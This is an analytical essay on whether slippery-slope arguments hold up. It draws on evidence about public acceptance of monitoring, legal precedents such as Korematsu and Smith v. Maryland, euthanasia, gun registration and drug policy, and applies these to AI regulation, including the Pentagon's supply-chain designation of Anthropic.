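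Gill, Bryan and Allen (2007), in *Public Perceptions of CCTV in Residential Areas*, also found that residents had supported the cameras because they expected them to deter crime. In Stockholm, by contrast, support grew even among people who saw no benefit. One possible reason is that Stockholm's drivers had to reorganise their lives around the congestion charge, while British residents didn't have to change anything for the cameras and so had less to rationalise. The British results count against the claim that people come to like any monitoring they live with, but they suggest that people can become less worried about an intrusion while also becoming less convinced that it is useful.

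### When support falls

Support can also fall as a policy expands. In Gothenburg, only 27% of people supported a congestion charge just before it began in 2013. *The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017) reports that 51% supported it in a poll in autumn 2014, although 55% had voted to abolish it in a referendum that September. The charge survived, and in January 2015 the city's peak rate rose by 22% to raise money rather than reduce congestion. By March 2016, support was falling again. Political scientists call a reaction thermostatic when people want less of a policy after the government supplies more of it. But a costly rail tunnel that the charge helped to fund was also becoming less popular.

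*Public acceptability of government intervention to change health-related behaviours* found a similar decline over time in support for alcohol controls in some surveys from Canada, the United States and Australia, although health measures generally became more popular after their introduction. Support fell mainly for intrusive measures, while support for banning alcohol advertisements on television held steady.

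American opinion on surveillance has shifted with threats and scandals. After the September 11 attacks, many Americans were willing to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism, but fewer felt that way a decade later. Worry about lost liberties grew in 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Concern moved back towards security after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino in late 2015.

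These swings can't show the effect of any one law, but they suggest that years of surveillance did not produce steadily growing acceptance. The bulk collection had been secret, so most people had no chance to get used to it before they learned of it. Opinion on Covid-19 contact-tracing apps is even harder to interpret, because governments introduced the apps when the virus was a grave threat and dropped them as it receded. A change in opinion could reflect either the app or the change in the danger.

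### Accepting A is not the same as supporting B

Most of these studies measured whether people came to accept monitoring after it began. A slippery slope also requires that monitoring make people more willing to support a further power, and few researchers have asked about that. A good study would question the same people about the further power before and after monitoring begins, and compare them with people in a place without monitoring.

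In 2013, more than 70% of Stockholm's residents supported the city's existing congestion charge, but Börjesson and Kristoffersson report that only 47% wanted to extend it to a major bypass. Many people had therefore accepted the charge without accepting its extension. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, we can't tell whether the original charge had raised support for the extension.

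The extension went ahead anyway in January 2016, along with a 75% rise in the peak charge for the inner city, and the media barely objected. Politicians had already earmarked the money for new metro lines. So B can follow A without majority support, if officials have their own reasons to want B and the public has stopped resisting. A's popularity may also make officials more willing to adopt B. *Support for a ban on characterizing flavours in cigarettes in the UK* found that approval of the ban rose after it began, and suggests that such increases may encourage governments to introduce further measures.

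Evidence from smoking bans gives little sign that accepting one ban leads people to want the next. Boderie and colleagues combined 99 studies from 33 countries and tested whether support for newer bans was higher in countries that already banned smoking in more kinds of indoor public places. They found no significant relationship for any of the four types of newer ban they tested. However, a comparison between countries could miss a change within one of them.

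Flight attendants at first seemed to show the opposite pattern. *Clear Skies and Grey Areas* reports that 76.7% of those who had worked before smoking was banned on aircraft wanted further smoking rules at airports, compared with 60.4% of those who started later. The gap shrank markedly after the researchers adjusted for factors such as exposure to smoke. People who remember the problem that the first rule solved may want more protection from that problem.

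Given these results, an attitude-altering slope is possible but should not be assumed. Even a small change in opinion could matter if the public were almost evenly divided on B.

### Monitoring AI companies and monitoring their users

Drivers in Stockholm pay the congestion charge themselves and smokers have to leave the bar, but hardly anyone will ever see a government test of an unreleased AI model. The public would therefore have little to get used to or rationalise. Voters could still infer from a testing law that such tests are proper, but only if they knew about it. The people most likely to change their attitudes are those who work with the tests, such as company engineers, government testers and legislators' staff. An official who has spent five years deciding whether models are safe enough to release may find it natural to judge the models' politics as well. The studies of drivers,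 smokers and residents provide little evidence about whether this would happen.

If a law required AI companies to scan users' conversations for attempts to build weapons and to report suspicious ones to the police, everyone who used a chatbot would be monitored, and the evidence on habituation would become much more relevant. Worries about privacy might fade after the scanning began, as with the British cameras. But the cameras filmed public streets, whereas people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and political views, so their concern might start higher and fade less.

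The likely justification would also be broader. If people accepted that the government may search private conversations to prevent serious harm, it could use the same reason to search for drug offences or plans for an illegal protest. It would only need to change the list of things the scanning looks for. Users would rarely hear about an attack the scanning had prevented, but they would hear about an innocent novelist it had reported to the police. They might lose faith in the system, as British residents did with cameras, or turn against it suddenly if a leak revealed that officials had been searching for something else.

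## How does a legal precedent get used for new purposes?

Once a court has approved A, officials who want B can cite the ruling, even if public opinion has not changed. Justice Robert Jackson gave the best-known warning about this in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). Fred Korematsu, an American citizen, was convicted for staying in his part of California after the army ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry to leave. The Court upheld his conviction 6–3. In a dissent quoted in FindLaw's *Korematsu v. United States Case Summary*, Jackson wrote that the principle the Court had approved now "lies about like a loaded weapon", ready for any authority that could plausibly claim an urgent need.

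### Why Jackson feared the ruling more than the order

Jackson thought the army's order would probably end with the war, and a new commander could revoke it sooner. If no court approved the order, it would remain a single abuse. But a Supreme Court ruling that the order was constitutional would outlast the war, and later judges would apply its reasoning to situations nobody had considered in 1944.

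Jackson had already seen this happen. In *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943), the Court unanimously upheld a curfew for people of Japanese descent. Jackson joined that decision, and the Chief Justice worded the opinion to cover only the curfew. Eighteen months later, the majority in *Korematsu* relied on the curfew ruling to uphold the removal of people from their homes. A wartime Court might have deferred to the army without that precedent, but having it meant that the majority did not need to write a new defense of racial discrimination.

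Barrett (2005), in a law journal article on Jackson's dissent, describes him as resigned to the possibility that civilian courts could not hold commanders to the Constitution in wartime. Jackson would have refused to convict Korematsu but would not have ordered the army to stop, which would have kept the principle out of the law without freeing anyone from the camps.

After *Korematsu*, American courts never again approved the mass removal of citizens because of their ancestry, but they did reuse the decision's statement that judges must give racial restrictions the "most rigid scrutiny". The Supreme Court quoted those words in 1967 when it struck down bans on interracial marriage. Later courts can therefore use a precedent in ways its critics would welcome.

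In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld President Trump's restrictions on entry from several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided" and had nothing to do with the case. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the majority was repeating *Korematsu*'s logic by accepting a weak claim of national security. If she was right, judges can explicitly reject a precedent and still repeat the deference to the government that made it dangerous.

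### From vaccination to sterilisation

During a smallpox outbreak in 1902, Cambridge, Massachusetts, required adults to get vaccinated or pay a $5 fine. Henning Jacobson refused both. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court ruled for the state, reasoning that a community may protect itself against an epidemic. The Court also suggested that judges could step in if officials insisted on vaccinating someone whose health would be seriously harmed.

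*Buck v. Bell* (1927) concerned Carrie Buck, whom Virginia wanted to sterilise because officials had labelled her "feeble-minded". The Supreme Court allowed it by eight votes to one. Justice Holmes wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes", and *Jacobson* was the only case he cited. He took it to mean that a state may override people's control of their own bodies for the public good. But Virginia faced no epidemic, Buck could not infect anyone, and she faced surgery, whereas the penalty in *Jacobson* was a $5 fine.

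The Court would probably have decided *Buck* the same way without *Jacobson*. Holmes also argued that a nation that asks its best citizens to die in war may ask for lesser sacrifices from others. He usually deferred to legislatures, and many educated Americans supported eugenics. But courts in several states had struck down earlier sterilisation laws, so Virginia's victory was not certain. *Jacobson* seems to have made the ruling slightly more likely and much more respectable. *Buck* probably contributed more than *Jacobson* to the sterilisations that followed. States eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws, most of them after 1927.

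In 2020, a federal appeals court relied on *Jacobson* for another purpose when it let Texas halt most abortions under a Covid-19 order postponing non-urgent surgery. The Supreme Court vacated that decision in 2021, after the dispute had become moot.

### From one suspect's calls to everyone's

In 1976, a Maryland woman who had been robbed began receiving threatening calls from a man who said he was the robber. Without a warrant, the police asked the telephone company to record the numbers dialled by a suspect, Michael Lee Smith. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that they didn't need one, because people knowingly give the company the numbers they dial and cannot expect them to stay private.

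The National Security Agency (NSA) later collected records of most Americans' calls, including numbers, times and durations, and kept them for five years. In 2013, a judge of the secret court that oversees such surveillance ruled that this was constitutional, reasoning that if one caller has no right to privacy in dialled numbers, millions of callers have none either. The judge applied the rule from *Smith* but ignored the facts of that case, in which the police recorded the numbers one suspect dialled over a few days to solve one crime.

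*Smith* probably mattered more than *Jacobson*. Without it, the government would have struggled to justify searching everyone's phone records, because the Fourth Amendment normally requires a reason to suspect someone. But the government could also have cited a 1976 case in which the Supreme Court adopted a similar rule for bank records. The NSA began collecting phone records in 2001 on the President's authority, and the surveillance court first approved the collection in 2006, so *Smith* did more to keep the programme going than to start it.

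The Supreme Court limited the rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of location records from Timothy Carpenter's mobile phone company, averaging 101 location points a day. The Court held, by five votes to four, that investigators generally needed a warrant for such records. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the records reveal a person's whole pattern of life, and that people who carry a phone cannot avoid creating them. The Court did not overrule *Smith*, so the Constitution still allows the police to record dialled numbers without a warrant.

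### How courts stop a slope

*Carpenter* is an example of distinguishing, in which judges leave an earlier ruling in place but explain why it does not cover the new case. Distinguishing lets courts draw a line between A and B, but only if the later judges want to, and four of the nine justices in *Carpenter* did not.

Courts can also read a statute narrowly. The government claimed that a law allowing it to demand records "relevant" to an investigation covered almost every telephone record in the country. In 2015, a federal appeals court in New York rejected that reading, so it did not need to decide whether the bulk collection programme was constitutional. Congress ended the programme later that year. By then it had run for about 14 years, mostly in secret, and courts can stop a slide only after someone who knows about it has sued.

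A court can also recognise a right that blocks B. In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the Supreme Court struck down a law that provided for sterilising some repeat thieves but exempted embezzlers. The Court called having children a basic civil right but did not overrule *Buck*. It based its decision on the unequal treatment, which Oklahoma could in theory have ended by sterilising embezzlers too. Volokh points out that equality rules can themselves create slippery slopes, because a court may decide that a government that has adopted A must also adopt B.

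### Precedents without a court

Officials can build a precedent by repeating an order that no court has approved, although Jackson treated such an order as a passing incident. In *United States v. Midwest Oil* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a president's power to withdraw public land from private claims, although no statute clearly granted it. Presidents had issued at least 252 similar orders, and Congress had known and not objected. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. Justice Frankfurter wrote in that case that a "systematic, unbroken, executive practice" like the one in *Midwest Oil* could help define the President's powers, but he found too few earlier seizures to amount to such a practice.

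AI companies may therefore help establish a government power by complying with it. A developer that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer to obey a legally doubtful order, like the export-control order Anthropic received in June 2026, rather than sue. One order is far fewer than 252, but the next administration could cite it as something the industry had accepted.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

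Anthropic did sue over a different order. Its contracts let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for most military purposes but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up the two restrictions, and in March 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Challenges under each law go to a different court, so two sets of judges considered much the same conduct.

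Anthropic won the first case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The 2010 law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the law was aimed at covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by publicly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Officials had complained of the company's "hostile manner through the press", and the day after the designation, one of them emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. The government conceded that no statute supported another of Hegseth's orders, which told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

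Anthropic lost the second case, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), by two votes to one on 25 September. That case concerned a 2018 procurement law with broader wording, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to "deny" or disrupt its function. The majority noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and that these restrictions had more than once blocked government users' requests. It held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law.

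The disagreement over the 2018 law was about whether it applies only to suppliers with a bad motive. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, quotes the majority as saying the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though the law's legislative history pointed to a different kind of threat.

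The government's supporters see a practical problem unrelated to punishing critics. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of essential software. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to label the company a security threat.

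On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending in late November. Morse expected the court to grant it, because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

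### What a later government could reuse

If the September ruling stands, a later government could reuse the principle that a supplier is a security risk if it openly prevents its product from doing something the government wants, whatever the supplier's reasons. Nearly every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Suppose a future administration asks a developer for a model that will draft dossiers on protest organisers, and the developer refuses. If officials could describe the work as lawful and important to national security, they could cite the ruling to exclude the developer from government contracts. Judge Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree or risk a designation.

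The 2018 law covers only government purchasing, so it cannot stop a company from selling to the public. To exclude a company, an agency head must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the law gives this power to the heads of other agencies as well as the Pentagon. And because Congress sent all challenges under this law to the D.C. Circuit, no other appeals court can adopt a narrower reading. The ruling will bind later panels of that court unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it. Judge Lin's decision does not bind other judges because it came from a trial court.

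Congress did not grant either power for AI safety. It passed the 2010 law because it feared attacks on military systems through their suppliers, and the 2018 law to keep risky technology out of government systems. Officials were able to punish an AI company with laws they already had, so the case is evidence about the chance of B without A, not an example of a government repurposing an AI safety power. It also shows the risk of loose wording, because the dispute depended on the phrase "otherwise manipulate". The FRONTIER Act's loose definition of "imminent" gives officials at least as much discretion. Congress could reduce that discretion by stating that refusing contract terms is never a ground for an order.

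### Constitutional limits on AI licensing

The First Amendment may stop some AI safety powers from growing, but nobody yet knows how much of AI it covers. A licensing rule for models could count as a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it occurs. Mark and Scher (2025), who favour restricting dangerous models, write in *Governing AI R&D* that the amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Vagle was less sure about weights. The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State* (1996), in which a federal trial court held that a researcher's encryption software was speech and that export licensing restrained it. An appeals panel agreed about source code, which people can read, but the court later withdrew that opinion, leaving the question open.

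Mark and Scher expect courts to allow licensing even if the First Amendment applies, as long as the procedure is fair. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film-censorship case, shows what fairness might require. The Supreme Court held that a censor must quickly either approve a film or go to court to prove that it can be banned, and that the court must rule promptly. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would have trouble meeting that standard because it could expire without ordinary court review. If courts decide that releasing a model is not speech, the developer will not be able to rely on *Freedman*.

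Secrecy rules for AI research would face a stricter test. Mark and Scher think a court would uphold them only if publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. They also argue that agencies cannot stretch old statutes to create a licensing system, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorise such important powers. That doctrine makes it harder to move from a reporting rule to licensing without a new vote in Congress.

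A court that upholds a modest AI law could create a precedent for a harsher one, depending on the reason it gives. Suppose Congress bans the release of models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and a developer sues. The court could uphold the ban on the ground that model weights are never speech. A later government that wanted to ban models for their politics could then cite that ruling, and a developer challenging the new ban would have to prove that officials were really trying to suppress ideas. The court could instead assume that weights are speech and uphold the ban because of strong evidence of the weapons risk. The original developer would lose either way, but the second ruling would be much less useful to the later government, which would have to show a comparable danger.

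## Were the predictions right about euthanasia, guns and drugs?

A legislator can understand how A could lead to B without knowing how often it does. Opponents of legal euthanasia, gun registration and drug reform have warned of slippery slopes for decades, so all three fields have records long enough to test their predictions.

A fair test of a slippery-slope prediction has four requirements, and few of the famous examples meet them all. Someone must have predicted B before it happened, because almost any law can look like the end of a slope in hindsight. The prediction must define B clearly enough for both sides to agree whether it has occurred. Someone must have measured B before and after A. There must also be a comparison, such as a similar place that refused A, to suggest what would have happened without A.

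### More deaths by euthanasia

Critics of legal euthanasia have predicted more deaths by euthanasia, broader eligibility, and more killing of patients who never asked to die. The evidence differs for each prediction.

Euthanasia deaths have risen steeply in the Netherlands and Belgium. Dutch courts effectively legalised euthanasia in 1984, and an Act of Parliament took effect in 2002. *Incidence of reported cases of euthanasia adjusted for demographic composition* gives 1,933 reported Dutch cases in 2005. NL Times' *10,341 euthanasia deaths last year* (2026) reports 10,341 in 2025, or 6% of all deaths. Belgium legalised euthanasia in 2002 and had 235 reported cases in 2003. Its Federal Commission for the Control and Evaluation of Euthanasia counted 4,486 in 2025.

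These figures alone do not establish a slope. A law that permits voluntary euthanasia is meant to allow some deaths by euthanasia, and anyone who thinks every such death is wrong is objecting to A itself. The growth matters more to people who accepted the law only for a few extreme cases. The Dutch Regional Euthanasia Review Committees, which review every reported case, wrote in their 2023 report that the precise reasons for the increase were unknown, though patients' wish for autonomy seemed to play a role.

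In Flanders, the Dutch-speaking half of Belgium, euthanasia rose from 1.9% of deaths in 2007 to 4.6% in 2013, according to survey results in *Recent Trends in Euthanasia and Other End-of-Life Practices in Belgium* (Chambaere, Vander Stichele, Mortier and colleagues, 2015). Requests rose from 3.5% to 6.0% of deaths, and the share that doctors granted rose from 56% to 77%. If doctors had kept granting 56%, the euthanasia rate in 2013 would have been about 3.4%, so a little over half of the rise came from more people asking and the rest from doctors agreeing more often. The higher approval rate is what an attitude-altering slope among professionals would produce, although doctors' views might have changed without the law.

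### Ending life without a request

The most serious prediction is that doctors who may kill patients at their request will start killing patients who have not requested it. In 1993, a majority of Canada's Supreme Court upheld the ban on assisted suicide, partly because Dutch doctors were supposedly killing patients without a request "to an increasing degree". Lewis (2007) notes in *The Empirical Slippery Slope from Voluntary to Non-Voluntary Euthanasia* that the judge who wrote this cited no source. He also could not have measured a trend, because the Netherlands had carried out only one national survey by then.

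Dutch researchers have now done seven. They take a sample of death certificates and ask the doctors involved whether the patient died from a drug that someone gave with the explicit aim of hastening death, and whether the patient had explicitly asked for it. The questions avoid the word "euthanasia" and have not changed since 1990. The results, as percentages of all deaths, are:

| | 1990 | 1995 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2021 |
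|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Ending life without an explicit request | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Euthanasia has therefore tripled while ending life without a request has fallen by more than half. The latest figure for ending life without a request is uncertain, because only 29% of doctors responded in 2021, compared with 78% in 2015, and the researchers found only nine cases. Some of the fall may also have happened because doctors now label these deaths differently. Doctors described six of the nine cases as palliative sedation, which means lowering a dying patient's consciousness to relieve suffering. Continuous deep sedation rose from 8% of deaths in 2005 to 23% in 2021, and earlier surveys might have counted some of those deaths as ending life without a request.

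Lewis argues that critics would have to prove both that the rate rose after legalisation and that legalisation caused the rise. The Dutch surveys can't show whether the rate rose after the court rulings of 1984, because nobody measured it before then. The legal scholar John Keown thought it had probably risen, since a rule requiring a request is harder to police once some euthanasia is allowed. Lewis answers that if legalisation had weakened doctors' inhibitions, the rate should have kept rising after 1990, but it did not.

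Supporters of legalisation sometimes argue that prohibition makes things worse by driving euthanasia underground. They cite an Australian survey, conducted while euthanasia was illegal there, which estimated that 3.5% of deaths involved ending a patient's life without a request. Critics have attacked the survey's methods. A study of six European countries in 2001 and 2002 found rates of 1.5% in Flanders, 0.6% in the Netherlands and 0.06% in Italy. Only the Netherlands had legalised euthanasia at the time, so the rate under a ban could be much higher or much lower than the Dutch rate. Lewis concludes that such comparisons support neither side, because countries have different medical cultures and started from different rates.

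Lewis thought the best test would be to repeat a Flemish survey from before Belgium's 2002 euthanasia law, and Chambaere and colleagues did so. Ending life without a request accounted for 3.2% of deaths in 1998, 1.5% in 2001, 1.8% in 2007 and 1.7% in 2013. The whole fall came before the law, and the rate barely moved afterwards. There was no similar region without a law for comparison, and the surveys are too small to rule out a slight rise, but they would have shown a large rise of the kind critics predicted.

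### Effects on vulnerable people

Another fear is that the people who die by euthanasia will mainly be poor, disabled or otherwise under pressure. The philosopher Margaret Battin and colleagues tested this in 2007 with data from the Netherlands and from Oregon, where doctors may prescribe lethal drugs for dying patients to take themselves. According to Science News' *No Slippery Slope*, they looked at ten groups, including women, people over 80, the uninsured and people with mental illnesses, and found that only people with HIV or AIDS were overrepresented. Battin supports legal assisted suicide, but anyone could check the method.

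Finlay objected in *Legal Physician-Assisted Suicide in Oregon and The Netherlands* that race, gender and income do not capture vulnerability, because emotional factors help drive the wish to die. The criticism is fair, since a rich man who feels he is a burden on his children would count as privileged in Battin's data. *Disability‐based arguments against assisted dying laws* reports that later studies in several countries also found no disproportionate effect on disabled people, but that there was little evidence from Canada. Canada matters most here because its law has changed the most.

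### Wider eligibility

The prediction that eligibility would widen has been more accurate. The Dutch Act was at first aimed at physical suffering, but den Exter (2025) notes in *Euthanasia Review Report* that its scope gradually extended to other conditions, including dementia and mental suffering. Parliament did not have to amend the Act for this, because the Act requires "unbearable" suffering with no prospect of improvement, and the review committees gave increasing weight to how patients experienced their suffering. In 2020, the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that a doctor may rely on an earlier written request from a patient with advanced dementia. The Act had always mentioned such requests, but few doctors had dared to act on them.

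Most of these extensions remain rare. Dutch reports of euthanasia for mental illness fell from 219 in 2024 to 174 in 2025, when they made up 1.7% of all euthanasia reports. Belgium extended its law to minors in 2014, and the Federal Commission for the Control and Evaluation of Euthanasia had recorded seven cases involving minors by the end of 2025. In 2024, the Dutch government set out conditions under which doctors may end the lives of incurably ill children aged one to twelve, who are too young to make a legally valid request. The government expected only a handful of cases a year, but it had officially accepted a practice that critics had predicted.

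Canada moved faster. Its Supreme Court reversed itself in *Carter v. Canada* (2015) and held that competent adults with a "grievous and irremediable" condition have a right to assistance in dying. The government had warned of a slippery slope, pointing to Belgium. The Court replied that its reasoning did not cover cases such as euthanasia for minors or for people with psychiatric disorders. Parliament's 2016 law was narrower than the ruling because it required that a patient's natural death be "reasonably foreseeable". A Quebec judge struck down that requirement in 2019, and Parliament removed it in 2021. The 2021 law also said that people whose only condition was a mental illness would become eligible two years later. Parliament has since postponed that change twice, and a 2024 law excludes them until 17 March 2027.

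In 2024, 16,499 Canadians had medically assisted deaths, about 5% of all deaths in Canada. Only around 4% of them were people whose natural death was not reasonably foreseeable.

Whether Canada went down a slippery slope on euthanasia depends on whether the first step was the 2016 law or the earlier *Carter* ruling. Eligibility widened within five years of the 2016 law. But the 2021 change mostly brought the law into line with *Carter*, which had never required a patient to be dying. The plan to include mental illness would be an expansion from either starting point, because it goes beyond what the Court had in mind, though it has not taken effect.

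Oregon, by contrast, has allowed assisted suicide since 1997 and still requires a prognosis of six months or less, although it has shortened some waiting periods and dropped its residency rule. Oregon's limit came from a statute that voters approved, whereas Canada's courts had declared a right to escape intolerable suffering, and it is hard to justify limiting that right to dying people. This fits the logical form of the argument, in which the reason a government gives for A can matter more than A itself.

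### Gun registration and confiscation

The Volokh Conspiracy notes that gun confiscation eventually followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but adds that no one can be sure registration helped cause it. "Confiscation" here means a ban that made owners give up guns they had held legally, usually for compensation. To sort out the causes, it would help to know whether officials used the register, whether a mass shooting explains the ban, and whether similar places without a register also confiscated guns.

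Britain has required a police certificate for pistols and rifles since 1920, when the government feared armed unrest after the First World War. It banned most semi-automatic rifles after a gunman killed 16 people in Hungerford in 1987. In 1996, a man killed 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane, and Parliament banned almost all private handguns the following year. Owners handed in about 162,000. The certificates made the ban easier to enforce because they listed each gun, so the police could check who had not complied. But handguns had been registered for 77 years before Parliament banned them, and the Dunblane killings explain the timing of the ban far better than the register does.

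In Australia, the order of events weakens the argument further. A gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in April 1996, and within two weeks the federal and state governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns. The same agreement required New South Wales, Queensland and Tasmania to start registering such guns, as several other states already did. In those three states a single massacre led to both registration and confiscation, so registration can't have caused confiscation. The registers may have mattered later. After two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in December 2025, New South Wales limited most owners to four guns, which would be very hard to enforce without records of who owns what.

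New York City is the best example for opponents of registration. The city began registering rifles and shotguns in 1967 and banned many semi-automatic models in 1991. Police then wrote to registered owners, telling them to surrender the guns, disable them or take them out of the city. No massacre in New York had prompted the ban, although American politicians had been debating such weapons since a school shooting in Stockton, California, in 1989. Officials plainly used the register to enforce the ban, but that doesn't prove that the council would have rejected the ban without it.

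Canada abolished a gun register first and banned guns later. After a man murdered 14 women at a Montreal engineering school in 1989, Parliament passed a law in 1995 that created a register of ordinary rifles and shotguns. The register cost far more than the government had promised, and in 2012 a Conservative government abolished it and had most of the records destroyed. So a register can be undone, even after 17 years. But in May 2020, days after a gunman killed 22 people in Nova Scotia, the cabinet banned about 1,500 models of "assault-style" firearms, and later orders added hundreds more. Some of these guns were still on a separate register for restricted weapons, but the government had no current national record of who owned many of the others. It has had to rely on those owners to come forward, and it extended the deadline several times.

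New Zealand did much the same. It stopped registering ordinary rifles and shotguns in 1983. In 2019, it banned most semi-automatic ones within a month of the Christchurch mosque shootings, then bought back more than 50,000 of them without knowing how many existed. It didn't open its new register until 2023, after the confiscation.

These cases suggest that mass shootings cause bans and that gun registers help governments enforce them. Easier enforcement might also make a ban more attractive to legislators, as in Volokh's street-camera example, but Canada and New Zealand adopted their bans without that advantage. In Canada, the cabinet's existing power to add guns to the prohibited list by order mattered more than the register, because it allowed the 2020 ban to take effect without a vote in Parliament.

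### Cannabis, Portugal and Oregon

When Californians voted to allow medical cannabis in 1996, opponents, including President Clinton's drug policy director, Barry McCaffrey, warned that it was a step towards general legalisation. California legalised recreational use 20 years later. By the end of 2025, 40 states allowed medical cannabis and 24 of them also allowed recreational use. All 24 had legalised medical use first.

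That prediction has a clear B, and it came true in more than half of the states. The medical laws probably helped. They gave officials practice at licensing growers and shops, and they created companies with money to spend on the next campaign. When recreational shops opened in Colorado in January 2014, the state initially licensed only existing medical sellers.

But public opinion changed everywhere during the same period. In Gallup's polls, support for legal cannabis rose from about a quarter of Americans in the mid-1990s to about two-thirds by 2020. A state with liberal voters would tend to adopt the medical law early and the recreational law later, even if the first had no effect on the second. No state has gone straight from a full ban to recreational sales, so no American comparison can separate these explanations. South Dakota came closest in 2020, when its voters approved medical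 and recreational cannabis on the same day, but the courts struck down the recreational measure. With medical cannabis in place, voters then rejected legalizing recreational use in 2022 and 2024.

In 2001 Portugal decriminalised possession of up to about ten days' supply of any drug. People caught with these amounts go before a panel that can refer them to treatment or fine them. Opponents predicted planeloads of drug tourists, who never came. In the 25 years since, Portugal has not gone on to legalise sales of heroin, cocaine or recreational cannabis. New HIV infections among people who inject drugs fell dramatically, but Portugal was expanding treatment and needle exchanges at the same time, so decriminalisation explains only part of the fall, and nobody knows how much.

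Oregon copied some of this in 2021, after 58% of voters approved a measure that replaced criminal penalties for possession with a $100 fine. People could avoid the fine by calling a health hotline, but very few did. Overdose deaths rose sharply, drug use in public became more visible, and the legislature made possession a crime again from September 2024. Oregon had reversed the policy in less than four years, without taking the next step that a slippery-slope argument would predict.

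Researchers disagreed about whether the measure caused deaths. The economist Noah Spencer estimated in 2023 that it had led to 182 extra overdose deaths in its first year. Michael Zoorob and colleagues found no such effect in 2024 once they accounted for fentanyl, a very strong opioid that reached Oregon's drug supply at about the same time as the new law. The reversal therefore does not prove that decriminalisation failed, but it shows that voters and legislators can retreat from a first step when they dislike what follows, whether or not that step caused it.

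### How both sides can cite the same data

People who want to prove or disprove a slippery slope can often do so by choosing when to stop counting. Catholic Moral Theology's *Euthanasia* quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who supports legal euthanasia, as saying correctly that it accounted for the same share of Dutch deaths in 2005 as in 1990. *End-of-life practices in the Netherlands under the Euthanasia Act* (van der Heide et al., 2007) also reported a modest decrease after the Act, perhaps because doctors were using more palliative sedation. But the 2005 rate turned out to be the low point of the later surveys, and by 2021 it had tripled.

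The choice of measure also matters. Dutch doctors ended patients' lives without a request in 0.3% of deaths in both 2015 and 2021, but the estimated number of such deaths rose from about 430 to about 520 because more people died in 2021, during the pandemic. Critics can therefore accurately cite the survey as evidence of an increase, and supporters as evidence of stability.

Other disputes are about values. A supporter of voluntary euthanasia may see Canada's 2021 law as correcting an unfair exclusion, while an opponent may see it as the B that everyone was told would never happen. They agree about what Parliament did, so more data will not help them. It would have helped if both had accepted a definition of B in 2016.

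### Why famous examples mislead

Slippery-slope predictions become famous when they come true. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* opens its conclusion with an example. In 1993, an official on the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, defended a rule about children's access to cigarette machines by denying that there was any "slippery slope" towards a total ban on smoking in public places. In 2000, the commission banned smoking in all public accommodations, including restaurants and taverns. But other places were also restricting smoking in restaurants by then, and Princeton might have done so without the earlier rule.

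Suppose 100 towns adopt A and 100 similar towns refuse it, and B follows in 15 of the first group and 12 of the second. Adopting A raises the probability of B by only three percentage points, but a writer who collects cases in which B followed A will find 15 examples and no exceptions. Towns where B did not follow rarely make the news. American machine-gun registration is a similarly overlooked case. Federal law has required owners to register machine guns since 1934, and when Congress stopped the sale of new ones to civilians in 1986, it let registered owners keep theirs.

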